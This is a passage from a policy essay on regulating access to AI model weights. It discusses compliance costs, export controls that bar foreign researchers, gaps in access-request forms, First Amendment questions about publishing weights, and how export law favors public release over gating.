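Public rules can cost more to follow than the license they support. Since January 2025, NIH has required people who request controlled-access data to meet a detailed federal security standard. If a funder required the same for a gated model, and 200 laboratories each had to spend $10,000 a year to comply, the $2 million total might be enough to run a shared hosted service instead. Rich universities could absorb the expense, but smaller ones might stop using the model.

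Foreign researchers would bear much of the burden. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in six countries, including China and Russia, from its controlled-access data, regardless of the individual researcher's record. Deemed-export rules can also exclude foreign students and staff at American universities. Rozenshtein warns that a control on Anthropic's weights could have kept out some of the people needed to fix the models.

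Current gates don't collect the information such rules would require. The AlphaFold 3 form collects the applicant's country of residence, but a deemed export depends on their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A developer would have to ask for that too, and a university would have to control which members of a laboratory could open the file. Other governments may impose their own limits. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

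The open-science objection is partly constitutional. US courts have treated source code as speech that the First Amendment protects. According to Lawfare, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a group of academics warned the government that courts might apply the same reasoning to export controls on publishing weights. Weights are harder to defend as speech, because nobody writes or reads them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should still include free-speech protections.

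Export law also favors public release over gating, which is the wrong incentive if the aim is safety. A developer that gates a risky model stays subject to the EAR, but can generally avoid them by posting the model for everyone. The Diffusion Rule created the same incentive. This exemption has a practical basis, since controlling a file that anyone can download is mostly futile. But a government that wanted to discourage the first public posting of a dangerous model would have to restrict publication itself, where the free-speech objection is strongest.
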